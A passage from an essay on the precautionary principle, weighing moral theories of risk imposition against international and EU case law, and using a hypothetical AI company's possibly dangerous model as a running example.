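4. Therefore, anyone who might expose others to such a threat must first take reasonable measures to protect them.

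On this argument, a company that ran no tests and set no limits on use wronged the people it exposed to the risk, even if the model turned out to be harmless. The company can't defend itself by saying the danger was uncertain, because that uncertainty made its conduct a gamble.

In Szentkirályi's view, a faint worry may give someone a reason to be careful without yet creating a duty, and the strength of the duty depends on the kind of uncertainty involved. What counts as due care also depends on who is acting and in what circumstances. According to Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar's *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (2023), he holds that each society has to settle the standard for itself.

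This duty requires only effort, which limits what it can justify. A company might test honestly for months, restrict access, monitor use, and still be unable to rule out mass harm. It has arguably taken due care, so the argument seems to allow it to proceed, but the burden-shifting version of the precautionary principle would stop it. The premise about gambling also needs more support. If the gamble harmed nobody, it isn't obvious what the company took from the people it put at risk.

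### How a danger that never existed can wrong someone

In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) tries to explain how a merely possible harm can infringe a right. The fear that exposure causes is at best a partial explanation, because people often don't know they are exposed, and when they do, someone has to judge whether their fear is reasonable.

The legal philosopher Stephen Perry considered a toxin that gives a severe lung disease to 25% of the workers who breathe it, because that share have a bodily trait that lets it act. Since each worker either has the trait or doesn't, the 25% figure describes the group and reflects what observers don't know. Perry concluded that the risk by itself does nothing to a worker without the trait. He still thought that imposing the risk could be wrong, because people have a secondary interest in the security of their basic interests. Steigleder finds this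 incomplete because it doesn't explain how the risk threatens the workers who were never going to fall ill.

Steigleder's own argument starts from the right not to be harmed. If others must not damage a worker's health, they can't be free to create a real possibility of damaging it, and nobody can rule out that possibility for any particular worker. But people can hardly avoid exposing each other to some risk, even though they can mostly avoid harming each other, so a right against all risk would take away much of everyone's freedom. He therefore concludes that people have a right not to be exposed to risks of relevant harm "without sufficient reasons".

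He then considers a danger that turns out not to have existed. Smith and Jones enter a room and find a pistol on a table. Neither knows whether it is loaded. On a whim, Smith aims it at Jones and pulls the trigger, and nothing happens, because the magazine is empty. Smith still acted wrongly, even if Jones never noticed, because a reasonable person would have had to assume beforehand that the pistol might be loaded.

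The company is in a similar position, and the later research doesn't excuse it. But the pistol is an easier case to judge, because everyone knows that pistols are often loaded and nobody has comparable experience of models that enable mass killing. Smith also had no reason to pull the trigger, while the company's model may have been useful to millions of people.

Other philosophers give different accounts of why imposing a risk is wrong. Claire Finkelstein argues that raising someone's probability of harm is itself a harm, so an airline harms its passengers by flying them on a plane with defective engines. John Oberdiek argues that risks limit people's safe options, as hidden traps limit where they can safely walk. His account has trouble with the harmless model, which never made any option unsafe, and Steigleder objects that it has the same trouble with workers whom the toxin can't affect.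 Steigleder's version relies on what people could reasonably believe at the time, so it seems best suited to a danger that nobody can measure.

### Why the right does not forbid driving

The standard objection to any right not to be put at risk is that it would forbid driving, since every driver might kill a pedestrian. Steigleder answers with a second principle, that people also have a right, within limits, to do things that may endanger others. He uses it to separate risks that are generally permissible from those that need special justification.

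A risk is generally permissible if the harm normally won't happen and would be minor, or if the person who caused it could and would make up for it. Someone may drink coffee over a borrowed book if she can afford to replace it, but not over a signed first edition. Driving can kill, but it is still permissible as long as the driver pays attention, because a careful driver on well-regulated roads can control the danger to pedestrians who follow the rules.

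AI companies might defend themselves by comparing themselves to careful drivers. Steigleder excludes this defence for dangers that could affect a great many people at once. Even if such a danger appears controllable, exposing people to it needs a special justification, and he recognises three.

- **Consent.** It has to come directly from the people exposed, who must be informed and free to refuse. A user who accepts a company's terms of service can't consent for the neighbours.
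- **More important rights.** Someone may damage property to save a life. Steigleder thinks that a very good chance of saving people from nearly certain harm might also justify imposing a smaller risk of serious harm on others, but only in an emergency and not as a standing practice.
- **Unavoidable risks of a beneficial practice.** A society may keep up a dangerous practice if that is the only way to prevent greater dangers, if it leaves every affected person's rights better protected overall, and if the community helps those who are unlucky. He thinks a market economy with functioning welfare institutions may qualify.

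A company would probably rely on the justification about beneficial practices, arguing that AI will protect people from disease as electricity protected them from cold and darkness. But it would have to show this benefit for each person exposed to the danger, since Steigleder doesn't allow a society to endanger some people only to improve the prospects of others. It would also have to compare the dangers that AI prevents with one that nobody can measure. Steigleder admits that this justification is easier to abuse than the others.

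For catastrophic dangers, he suggests that it may be necessary to err towards too much protection rather than too little, unless the protective measures could themselves lead to catastrophe. This is a precautionary principle within a theory of rights, but he mentions it only in passing and doesn't derive it from the rights. It therefore remains open whether the duty supports this preference for caution or whether the preference needs a separate justification.

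Steigleder also argues that the state has a duty to protect people from wrongful risks without needlessly restricting everyone else. The state has this role because a private person cannot inspect or stop a model. Some lawyers find a similar duty in the legal right to life.

### Risks that each person could accept

Contractualism is the moral theory that an act is permissible only if the agent can justify it to each person it affects. Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, uses it to argue that regulators should be more cautious than they would be under cost-benefit analysis. Since Ronald Reagan's presidency, American executive orders have required federal agencies to choose rules that maximise net benefits to society. This standard allows a large gain for some people to outweigh a loss for others, which contractualists reject.

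Morgan-Knapp's argument depends on when people give or refuse their consent. Suppose that pollution gives each of a million people a 1 in 500,000 chance of fatal cancer, so that about two of them will die. Those two could not accept the outcome, but a test based on their refusal would forbid almost everything, including driving to a café. Morgan-Knapp therefore asks what people could reasonably accept beforehand, when nobody knows who will die. If each of the million expects to gain more from the industry than they lose from the tiny risk, each has reason to agree, and contractualism then permits whatever cost-benefit analysis permits.

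The two methods differ when some people can expect from the start to lose. Morgan-Knapp gives the example of someone who lives near shale gas wells, risks having polluted water, and has no land worth leasing to the drillers. The region may gain overall, but that is no reason for this person to accept the loss. Morgan-Knapp concludes that regulators should allow a risky activity only if nobody can expect to be worse off because of it.

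This seems to bring back the problem about driving, because there are always people with nothing to gain. The Amish, for example, don't fly, but a plane could crash on them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson tried to avoid the problem by judging whole sectors, such as transport, but the Amish may lose from transport as a whole. Morgan-Knapp's solution is to change who gains. Regulators can require extra safety measures, or make the people who profit pay those who would otherwise lose. A tax on air travel could support Amish schools. Companies could also pay into a fund for future victims, in proportion to the risk they impose.

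The AI company might therefore be permitted to run the model if every bystander received enough in return. But working out how much is enough requires an estimate of the risk. Suppose people would accept $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of death, and that the payment rises in proportion to the risk. If the model gives each of 300 million bystanders a one-in-ten-million chance of dying, the company owes each of them $1, or $300 million in total. If the chance is one in a thousand, it owes each of them $10,000, or $3 trillion in total. When the evidence fits both estimates, neither the company nor the bystanders can tell whether an offer is fair.

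Compensation after the event also does little for people who die at once, as Morgan-Knapp notes, so they would have to be compensated in advance. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no company left to pay the survivors.

A contractualist could say that nobody has to accept a risk that can't be estimated. This would be a strong form of precaution, but it needs its own argument, because bystanders who hope the model will produce a cure for their illness might reasonably accept the risk. Contractualism therefore explains well why the company has to justify its actions to each person, but is less helpful on what the company should do when nobody can estimate the risk.

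### When nobody could have foreseen the harm

It's widely held that people are not to blame for consequences they couldn't have foreseen. This threatens any attempt to ground precaution in duty, since precaution is meant for cases where foresight is poor. Ekeli (2004), in *Environmental Risks, Uncertainty and Intergenerational Ethics*, argues that harm counts as foreseeable if people could have foreseen a *risk* of it. Nobody can be certain of the effects of any action, so if responsibility required certainty, nobody would ever be responsible for anything.

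On this reading, a developer that knows its tests can't rule out mass harm has foreseen the risk. If it goes ahead, and the risk is substantial and unjustified, it is reckless. A developer that never ran the tests is negligent, like someone who fires at another person with a gun they believe is empty but haven't checked. A developer has an excuse only if it could not have known what might go wrong.

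The excuse that nobody could have foreseen a harm may be weaker for new technology. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1986 that experience gives people reason to expect harmful surprises from unfamiliar technologies, even when they can't predict which ones. He thought this created a duty to guard against what is "almost a complete unknown". Ekeli shares this intuition, though he mostly writes about harms that people can foresee. Hacking's argument seems to fit AI well, because researchers know that models sometimes have abilities that testers missed. A developer can foresee that it may have missed one, even if it can't tell which, so it could have a duty to release the model gradually, watch how people use it and remain able to withdraw it. Here precaution adds something to the ordinary duty to avoid foreseeable harm.

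Such a duty must have some limit, or it would cover every imaginable harm. The philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols rejects a single precautionary principle for every case and defends separate principles for different kinds of threat. Her catastrophic precautionary principle calls for precautions against a threat of catastrophe if there is a scientifically plausible account of how the harm could come about, even if its precise probability is unknown. A developer would have to take seriously a documented way that its model's abilities could lead to the release of a pathogen, but not the bare thought that any computer might somehow end the world.

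Limiting the principle to catastrophes makes it easier to apply but doesn't explain why they deserve special caution. Harm increases by degrees, and a regulator who is especially cautious only about catastrophes might accept near-certain damage just short of one to avoid slightly raising a tiny chance of one. The threshold needs some justification besides the size of the loss, such as a duty not to risk people's lives or basic rights.

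### People who do not exist yet

Future people can't consent, and nobody knows what they'll want or what technology they'll have. Ekeli therefore limits responsibility towards them to what we can foresee with some confidence, such as their need for food, water, air and protection from lethal disease. If scientific scenarios indicate that an activity threatens their ability to meet such needs, the people responsible should give it up, regulate it to make the harm less likely, or set aside resources and knowledge that would help later generations cope. Competing considerations can outweigh this norm, such as the same basic needs of people alive today.

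He rejects the reply that future technology will solve the problem. Nobody knows whether it will, and people who impose a serious danger can't excuse themselves by hoping that others will find a remedy.

This norm covers an AI model that could help destroy harvests or spread a lasting disease. It gives less protection against a future in which AI systems keep people healthy and well fed but leave them no say in how they live. Ekeli doubts that anyone has much reliable knowledge of what distant generations will need beyond survival and health, though he doesn't rule it out. A defender of a wider duty would have to argue that people will always need some control over their own lives. That seems plausible, but it is harder to establish than their need for water.

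Ekeli also mentions, and sets aside, a philosophical difficulty. Large policies affect who meets whom and therefore who is born. If developers were more cautious now, different people would exist in 200 years, so it's unclear that recklessness makes any particular future person worse off. This is a problem for a duty not to harm individuals, but not for a standalone view that regards famine or disease as bad, whoever suffers it.

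When scientists disagree about whether a harmful scenario is credible, Ekeli sees some merit in letting experts and the people affected decide together, with someone representing future generations. Even then, the interests of future generations may conflict with one another, for example if an activity helps the next few generations but harms later ones.

### The people AI might save

A duty to prevent harm doesn't always favour caution. If a model would help doctors cure patients, holding it back leaves those patients unprotected from their illness. A state that must protect bystanders from the model presumably also has some duty to these patients.

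Ekeli gives the example of a vaccine that seriously harms a very few people but saves many from a deadly disease. He doubts that the duty not to harm must always take priority in such a case. To decide whether a risk is reasonable, he would consider how valuable the activity is to society, how serious the harm would be, how many people it could affect and how likely it is. Nobody knows how likely the harm is in the AI case, so this part of his test is no easier to apply than expected value.

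One way to favour bystanders is to use human rights as a threshold, so that avoiding rights violations takes priority over other gains, however large. This explains why people may take risks with their own lives that they may not impose on others, since they can waive their own rights but nobody else's. Combined with maximin, however, the threshold can fail to settle which precaution to choose. Suppose doctors have begun to suspect that asbestos causes lung disease, and that either strict safety rules with further research or a complete ban would adequately protect workers. Maximin doesn't decide between them. Steel's requirement to choose the least burdensome acceptable precaution works better, and favours the safety rules.

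The threshold still needs a theory of which harms violate rights. If only the deaths that a dangerous model causes violate rights, the regulator in the release example must use the narrow count and refuse. If the patients whom a safe model would save have a right to help, their deaths matter in the same way, and the regulator must use the wide count. Steigleder believes people have some rights to assistance, so he can't ignore the patients. He can say that their right to help doesn't normally entitle anyone to risk other people's lives for them, but he allows exceptions in emergencies. The choice between the two counts therefore depends on how much stronger the duty not to endanger people is than the duty to rescue them. The grounded view makes this question explicit, but its defenders disagree about the answer.

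### Precaution as politics

Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, philosophers at the University of Granada, argue that the precautionary principle is political rather than moral. If they are right, a regulator could be obliged to take precautions even if no moral duty requires it.

They concede that good decisions don't always put safety ahead of gains. Supporters of a rival "proactionary" principle argue that people do better by trying new things and learning from mistakes, and heroes have moral reasons for taking great risks. The two philosophers argue that precaution becomes obligatory when someone imposes a risk on people who haven't consented. They agree with the philosophers Petrenko and McArthur that nobody may play Russian roulette with another person's head, however small the chance of death or large the benefit. They also hold that this would be wrong even with a toy gun that only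 splashed water.

They nevertheless think that governments can't follow this moral rule directly. Road traffic kills people who never agreed to the danger, and societies accept this for faster and cheaper transport. Moral obligations don't give way to such non-moral goals, they argue, so a different principle must guide policy. In their view, this principle requires governments to reconcile the moral obligation with the community's other needs and values. It binds a government because the community wants protection from risks its members haven't consented to, and good politics consists of pursuing the community's own ends well.

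The traffic argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the moral obligation is absolute. If, as Steigleder argues, people have a right only against risks imposed without sufficient reasons, then a society that permits careful driving is applying a moral rule that already allows justified risks, rather than overriding morality.

Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar also offer a procedure. Applied to the company's model, it would require critics to establish that:

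- the model's purpose is to produce something valuable, and it can do so;
- it is scientifically plausible that the model could cause mass death;
- mass death is a significant harm;
- there is no morally acceptable situation in which the potential victims would knowingly agree to the risk;
- the benefits would not make up for the deaths if they occurred.

If all five claims hold, the company must use a workable alternative that achieves the same purpose without imposing a risk on people who haven't consented to it. If no such alternative exists, the company must adopt satisfactory safeguards. If there are no satisfactory safeguards either, the government should ban the model until new evidence justifies reconsidering the ban. This approach is more useful than simply appealing to safety, because critics have to acknowledge the model's benefits from the start and don't have to supply a probability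 of harm.

However, the claim about consent brings back a duty. The claim is that people shouldn't have to bear dangers they would never have agreed to, and the two philosophers explicitly call this a moral obligation. Their principle therefore gets its political authority from the community's goals but takes part of its content from a prior duty. This supports the standalone view of the principle's authority, but counts against that view of its content.

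Relying on the community's goals also has a drawback. On this view, a country suffering from famine may rightly care less about food safety than a rich one. By the same reasoning, a country could decide that leadership in AI mattered more than the safety of people abroad. Its government might then have no political reason to protect them, even though they would be in just as much danger.

### Prudence, caution and standards of evidence

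Other accounts are meant to work without any moral claims. The simplest appeals to prudence, but prudence protects only what the decision-maker already cares about. If an AI company's engineers are willing to accept the danger in return for wealth and fame, prudence gives them no reason to consider a family in another country who will get neither.

The philosopher Per Sandin treats caution as a virtue. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his version of the principle is that people should do what a cautious agent would do in the circumstances. This may work well for a regulator who knows how past failures happened, but caution is always about something in particular, which need not be harm to others. A cautious burglar wears gloves and checks for alarms to avoid being caught. Sandin's agent will be cautious for the sake of the people a model endangers only if the agent already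 cares about them or recognises an obligation to them.

Under David Resnik's version of the precautionary principle, decision-makers should take reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats. This is very close to a duty of due care. If the principle covers threats to other people and sets out what a developer should do to protect them, it's hard to see how the standalone view differs from one based on such a duty, except in name. If it covers only threats to whatever the decision-maker values, it's a rule of prudence again.

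Accounts that treat precaution as a standard of evidence look more independent of a duty to prevent harm, because they concern what to believe. The philosopher Hans Jonas recommended giving more weight to pessimistic forecasts than to optimistic ones. Under this kind of rule, a weak sign that an AI model could help make a pathogen would count for more than an equally weak sign that it couldn't. John Harris and Søren Holm object that such a rule will distort people's beliefs over time, since it discounts evidence on one side only. Stephen John suggests avoiding this problem by separating ordinary science, which seeks the truth, from regulatory science, which mainly tries to reduce risk and avoid harm. A laboratory can then report that the evidence is inconclusive while a regulator treats the same evidence as enough to act on.

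That division is sensible, but it needs a reason why the regulator should worry more about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm. "Harm" alone doesn't imply a duty, because people can think deaths are bad without thinking that anyone in particular must prevent them. "Protection" comes closer, since somebody has to provide it for somebody else. A legislature could give its agency a legal mandate to act on weaker evidence, whatever the moral theory behind it, but the legislature would still need a reason for caring more about missed dangers. If the dangers fall mostly on people who get none of the benefits, a duty to those people is the most natural reason.

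### What each side has to concede

The view that precaution rests on a duty to prevent harm explains why the company had to answer to people who never used its model, and why good luck doesn't absolve it. Defenders of this view must concede that the duty doesn't determine how much evidence is enough or how to compare bystanders with patients. They must also revise the ordinary idea of responsibility if the duty is to cover harms that nobody can yet describe. After that revision, precaution isn't redundant, because it supplies part of what the duty requires. A duty to others also can't explain why people should be cautious when only their own lives are at stake.

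Defenders of the standalone view can still account for that last case, and for a community binding its own government to be careful. But they have to concede that prudence, caution and standards of evidence don't give the company a reason to protect strangers unless it also has a reason to care about them. That reason needn't be a duty, since a general concern for human welfare would also count the strangers' deaths. But that concern would let a large enough benefit to others outweigh those deaths, and it would give the strangers no separate complaint that nobody had asked for their consent.

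On Steigleder's account, someone living abroad would have that complaint whether or not the company's own country valued her safety. But a moral complaint against a foreign company doesn't give her a court that will hear it or a government that has to act on it.

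## Deep-sea mining and climate change: precaution inside the duty of states to prevent damage

Someone endangered by a foreign company usually can't take that company's government before an international court, but her own government may be able to. States owe one another a duty to prevent serious damage across their borders. Arbitrators stated this duty in 1941 in a case about a smelter at Trail, Canada, whose fumes had drifted into the United States. They held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. They limited this to cases with serious consequences and "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury.

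Kanehara (2024), in *Applicability of the Precautionary Principle Reconsidered*, finds two compromises in this formula. One is between Canada's right to use its territory and the right of the United States to keep its territory free of physical changes it hasn't permitted. The other is between protecting the environment and letting industry operate. Requiring clear evidence may have been fair when people could trace the smelter's fumes, but under that standard a state could ignore every danger that scientists suspect but can't yet prove. International judges have since used precaution to narrow this gap.

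### Nauru's question about the seabed

The seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention calls the Area, holds metal-rich lumps known as polymetallic nodules. A private company may mine there only if a state sponsors it and the International Seabed Authority approves its plans.

In April 2008 two companies, one sponsored by Nauru and the other by Tonga, applied to the Authority to explore the seabed. Nauru, a small Pacific island state, had neither the money nor the technology to mine for itself, and worried about what it might owe if its company caused damage. It argued that a country that allows mining on land generally risks only what it already has, such as its own environment, while a sponsor of seabed mining might lose more than it has. In March 2010 Nauru proposed that the Authority ask for a legal opinion. The Authority's Council replaced Nauru's specific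 questions with three general ones about what sponsoring states must do, how far they are liable when a contractor breaks the rules, and what measures they must take.

The questions went to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a court in Hamburg that hears disputes under the Convention. Eleven judges answered them in *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011).

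### Why ignoring a warning breaches the duty

The Convention makes sponsoring states responsible for ensuring that their contractors follow the rules. The Chamber held that this is a duty of due diligence, which concerns the state's conduct, not the result. The state must "deploy adequate means" and do its utmost to make the company comply. It can't simply say that it doesn't answer for private conduct, since that would make sponsorship a formality. But a state that has passed suitable laws and enforced them isn't liable merely because the company broke them, so Nauru wouldn't have to answer for every breach by a company it only partly controlled.

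The care required depends on the circumstances. A measure that was adequate ten years ago may become inadequate as scientists learn more. Riskier activities also require more care, so a sponsoring state generally has to do more to prevent damage from extraction than from exploration.

In paragraph 131, the Chamber said that a sponsoring state must take all appropriate measures to prevent damage from its contractors' activities even when the evidence about possible effects is insufficient, as long as there are "plausible indications of potential risks". A state that disregards such indications has not been diligent. This threshold is much lower than the clear and convincing evidence that the Trail arbitrators required, but higher than the bare possibility of harm that some versions of the precautionary principle accept as enough, which makes those versions unworkable.

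Suppose a few studies suggest that clouds of sediment from mining could smother animals far from the site, while others find little effect. On the Chamber's reasoning, Nauru can't approve the work without precautions while it waits for scientists to agree, but it doesn't have to ban mining either. It could require the company to study the sediment before starting, and then to compare a mined area with an untouched one, a method included in the Authority's regulations. If Nauru did this and the damage was still worse than anyone expected, it would have a good defence.

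Precaution can bind states without relying on due diligence. The Authority's regulations on nodules and on sulphides, another kind of seabed ore, expressly require sponsoring states to apply Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. The Chamber held that the regulations turn this non-binding statement into a binding obligation, and listed it among the states' "direct obligations". Under the regulations, precaution therefore binds because a rule-maker adopted it, and it doesn't have to be derived from a duty to prevent harm. Where the regulations don't apply, the Chamber relied on due diligence.

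The standard contract for exploring sulphides required a precautionary approach, but the one for nodules didn't mention it. The Chamber held that sponsoring states' general duty still required them to make nodule companies adopt the approach. Because the requirement came from the duty and not the contract, the ruling supports the grounded view as a claim about what makes precaution binding.

The Chamber cited little authority for treating precaution as part of due diligence. Its main precedent was ITLOS's *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases (Provisional Measures)*, a 1999 dispute in which Australia and New Zealand asked the tribunal to restrain Japan's fishing. The three countries agreed that the stock was severely depleted, but the science on how to conserve it was uncertain. The tribunal told them to act with "prudence and caution" and ordered temporary measures. This is a fairly weak precedent,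 because everyone accepted the danger and the uncertainty was about the remedy.

The idea of diligence itself is a better reason to include precaution in the duty to prevent damage, because ignoring a plausible warning is careless for the same reason as firing a pistol without checking whether it is loaded.

### Two opinions on climate change

The full tribunal applied this reasoning to greenhouse gases in ITLOS (2024), an opinion issued on 21 May at the request of a commission of small island states. Article 194 of the Convention obliges states to take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control pollution of the sea. The tribunal held that greenhouse gas emissions count as pollution under this article and that the obligation is one of due diligence.

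The tribunal gave two arguments for precaution. In paragraph 213 it called precaution "implicit in the very notion of pollution of the marine environment", because that notion covers potential as well as actual harm. States that must prevent pollution therefore can't wait for proof of harm. In paragraph 242 the tribunal repeated the Chamber's view that precaution is part of diligence. It added that a state can fail in diligence by not adequately accounting for a risk, as well as by disregarding it, even if there is insufficient evidence of how probable and severe the harm would be.

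In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, gave its own opinion on climate change at the request of the General Assembly. It relied partly on customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law, whether or not they have signed a treaty. Customary law includes a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. The court found that this duty covers harm that builds up from everyone's emissions, rejecting some participants' argument that it covers only direct harm from one country to another, as at Trail. A state may have to help prevent a danger to which it contributes only a part, even if its share is difficult to identify.

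This duty arises only when there is a risk of significant harm, which depends on how probable or foreseeable the harm is and how severe it would be. The more probable and severe the harm, the more a state has to do. It must pass and enforce laws, assess risks, and sometimes notify and consult other states. It must also look for the scientific information it needs to judge the danger, so ignorance isn't automatically an excuse. A state may have an excuse if it lacks the resources to obtain that information or act on it.

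The court agreed with paragraph 131 of the seabed opinion and concluded that precaution "guides States in the determination of the required standard of conduct". Its wording was a little guarded, though. It said that states "are required" to act on reliable evidence of a risk, but only that they "should" not delay because of uncertainty.

The court also held that precaution isn't one of the "standalone obligations" under the climate treaties and only guides how the treaties are interpreted. "Standalone" has a narrower meaning here than in the philosophical debate, because the court was describing what the treaties oblige states to do. It took no position on whether precaution needs a moral duty to justify it.

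Both courts called for "stringent" diligence on emissions, but they would very probably have done so without relying on precaution. The International Court of Justice considered the specific character of the climate risk "indisputably established", and ITLOS relied on the same body of science. The seabed opinion is a better test of what precaution adds, since paragraph 131 is about what a state must do when the evidence is insufficient.

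Both courts also recognised limits on what a state has to do. Richer states must do more than poorer ones, although even a poor state must do what it can. Cost matters too, because Principle 15 refers to cost-effective measures and the United Nations court treated the price of a technology as relevant to whether a state can reasonably be expected to use it. The judges also recognised that precautions can be dangerous, which is close to Sunstein's complaint. The Convention forbids states to deal with one kind of pollution by transforming it into another, and ITLOS warned that engineering the oceans to counter climate change could break this rule. Apart from cost-effectiveness, these limits come from the duty to prevent harm and the surrounding treaties, so precaution depends on that duty and those treaties for part of its proportionality.

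### Who has to prove the danger

A duty to take plausible warnings seriously is a mandatory version of precaution. States have had less success arguing for the version that shifts the burden of proof. The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river that forms its border with Argentina. Argentina argued that the treaty governing the river called for a precautionary approach, and that Uruguay therefore had to prove there would be no significant damage. The court accepted that precaution might be relevant to interpreting the treaty, but held that this didn't reverse the burden of proof.

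Gaps in the evidence therefore counted against Argentina. The International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations by failing to co-operate with Argentina and the river commission while the mills were being planned. But it found no breach of Uruguay's substantive obligations to protect the environment, and the mill that Uruguay had already allowed to open stayed open. According to International Law Observer's *ICJ delivers judgment in Pulp Mills dispute*, there wasn't enough evidence for Argentina's claims about pollution.

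Ireland had made a similar argument in the *MOX Plant* case of 2001, when it asked the Hamburg tribunal to stop Britain from starting up a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield. It argued that precaution required Britain to show that discharges into the Irish Sea would do no harm. The tribunal didn't think the situation urgent enough to halt the plant, but ordered the two countries to exchange information and consult each other about the risks. The United Nations court later cited the case as support for a customary duty to co-operate in protecting the environment.

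These rulings concern what one state must prove when it accuses another, so a government can still require companies to prove their products safe under its own laws. The duty to prevent harm also leaves some of the investigating to whoever proposes an activity. In *Pulp Mills*, the court held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment for industrial projects that may do significant harm across a border. A seabed mining company likewise has to submit an assessment with its application, but it doesn't have to prove that there is no danger.

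Precaution is also hard to enforce between states. Advisory opinions carry great authority but don't bind states as judgments do. ITLOS conceded that tracing damage in one country to another's emissions would be difficult, though it held that the duty applies regardless. Under this law, the people in danger depend on their own government to bring a claim, and it may decline for diplomatic reasons.

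### Does the duty need precaution as well?

In these opinions, the duty to prevent harm defines what states must protect and makes precaution binding outside the seabed regulations. Arguably, the duty also depends on precaution. If only foreseeable harm can trigger it, then the duty, like moral responsibility, has a gap where dangers are poorly understood. Kanehara holds that precaution requires more of states than prevention does. Under the Trail formula alone, states could defend inaction by pointing to gaps in the science, and would have a reason to leave those gaps open.

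This argument was stronger in 1941 than it is now. The United Nations court considers severity as well as probability, so even a fairly small chance of a catastrophe could trigger the duty, which also requires states to look for evidence. This brings back the worry that the duty makes precaution redundant, but precaution still adds something when nobody can estimate the probability, because it gives a state grounds to act on plausible indications of danger. It also helps with a question that a duty to investigate leaves open, which is what the state should do while the investigation continues or if it ends without an answer.

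The court didn't make it entirely clear whether precaution lowers the threshold for the duty or only raises the standard of care. It discussed precaution as part of the required conduct, which matters once the duty has arisen, and it held that the duty arises only when there is a risk of significant harm. Yet it also agreed that a state fails in its diligence if it disregards plausible indications of potential risks. Read strictly, these statements would allow a state to breach the duty before anyone had established the risk that gives rise to it. The most sensible interpretation is probably that plausible indications count as a risk for this purpose. In that case precaution does lower the threshold, and the duty depends on precaution as well as the other way round.

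Kanehara worries that the threshold for applying the principle could become too low. If alleging a risk of damage were enough, whoever made the allegation first would win. This matters in practice for Japan, which faced an international reaction when it released treated water containing tritium into the sea. She wants clearer conditions for applying the principle, so that it balances the environment against development as the older duty to prevent damage did. The "plausible indications" test is a start, but leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever applies it.

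### Custom, and dangers outside the environment

Lawyers disagree about whether precaution is customary law in its own right. If it is, it could bind states even where no treaty or duty of prevention applies. The Dutch legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2002 that precaution had already become customary. In their textbook on international environmental law, Philippe Sands, Jacqueline Peel and their co-authors describe precaution's status as still evolving.

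In paragraph 135 of the 2011 opinion, the Chamber observed that the growing number of treaties containing precaution had "initiated a trend towards making this approach part of customary international law". A commentary from ASIL, the American Society of International Law, suggested that this was perhaps the most significant thing the Chamber had said about precaution. Later judges have been slow to say that the trend is complete. In 2024 ITLOS quoted the same sentence and went no further. In 2025 the United Nations court recognised the duties to prevent harm and to co-operate as customary rules, and listed precaution separately, among the principles that guide the interpretation of such rules. It did not call precaution a customary obligation, but it did include it in the applicable law, unlike the "polluter pays" principle. The World Trade Organization's judges have also avoided deciding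 whether precaution is customary law.

The answer may not matter much for many environmental disputes, because precaution already binds states through the duty of prevention, but it matters more for other dangers. The duty to prevent harm has never been limited to the environment. In 1949, in a case about mines that had damaged British warships off Albania, the International Court of Justice held that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of others. When the court explained due diligence in its climate opinion, it borrowed from its 2007 judgment on the duty to prevent genocide.

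These courts have discussed precaution in a narrower range of disputes, concerning pollution, the seabed and fish. Principle 15 itself begins "In order to protect the environment". Kanehara notes that neither prevention nor precaution is necessarily limited to environmental harm. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, go much further, arguing that precaution is a general principle of international law that covers any threat to humanity's existence, including AI, though they acknowledge that its exact contours remain in dispute.

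A state that knows a company on its territory is about to cause serious harm abroad plausibly has a duty to intervene, whatever the technology. It's less certain that the state must act on plausible indications alone. The word "knowingly" in the 1949 judgment suggests a higher threshold, but the Chamber's reasoning about diligence doesn't seem to depend on the danger being environmental. It is therefore defensible to extend that reasoning to other dangers, though neither the Hamburg tribunal nor the court in The Hague did so in these cases.

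## Antibiotics, lead and benzene: what courts ask of regulators who act before proof

Between states, precaution binds mainly as part of due diligence. Inside the EU or the United States, disputes usually arise when a regulator restricts a product and the company selling it argues that nobody has proved it dangerous. Judges must then decide whether the regulator had the power to act and how much evidence it needed. These cases would strongly support the standalone view if precaution by itself gave the regulator that power, but they support it much less if lawmakers had already given the regulator a mandate to protect people and precaution only governed how the regulator used it.

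### The ban on virginiamycin

European farmers used to mix small doses of antibiotics into animal feed to make pigs and poultry grow faster. This worried doctors because bacteria that survive an antibiotic multiply in the animals' guts, and people can pick them up from meat or livestock. The bacteria may then cause an infection that the antibiotic can't cure, or pass their resistance genes to other bacteria in the human gut. Virginiamycin, which Pfizer made, caused particular concern because it belongs to the same family as medicines that doctors hoped to use when other antibiotics failed.

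Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed in January 1998 and asked the EU to do the same. Researchers had found resistant bacteria in animals, and a Danish experiment indicated that resistance could pass between gut bacteria in live rats. But nobody had established how often this happened in people, or that it had made any patient's infection untreatable. In July the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark.

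EU farm ministers, meeting as the Council, banned it anyway in December. The ban covered four of the eight antibiotic feed additives on sale in Europe and was likely to cost the industry €180 million a year in revenue, according to European Voice (1999), a Brussels newspaper.

Pfizer challenged the ban in court and asked the judges to suspend it until they had decided the case. The president of the EU's lower court refused, according to a 1999 press release from the European Court of Justice, because he could not rule out that antibiotics in feed would increase resistance in human medicine, which would have very serious consequences for public health.

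Three years later, the lower court, the Court of First Instance, upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Pfizer had argued that the ministers misjudged the risk, misapplied the precautionary principle, gave inadequate reasons and defeated its legitimate expectations. The court rejected all of these claims, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP 2002).

The judges reasoned that precaution applies by definition where the science is uncertain, so it would make no sense to demand conclusive evidence that a risk is real or of how serious its effects would be. But they held that a preventive measure can't rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" that nobody has scientifically verified. The scientific data available at the time must adequately support the suspicion, even if they don't fully prove it. The judges also said that regulators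 may not insist on zero risk.

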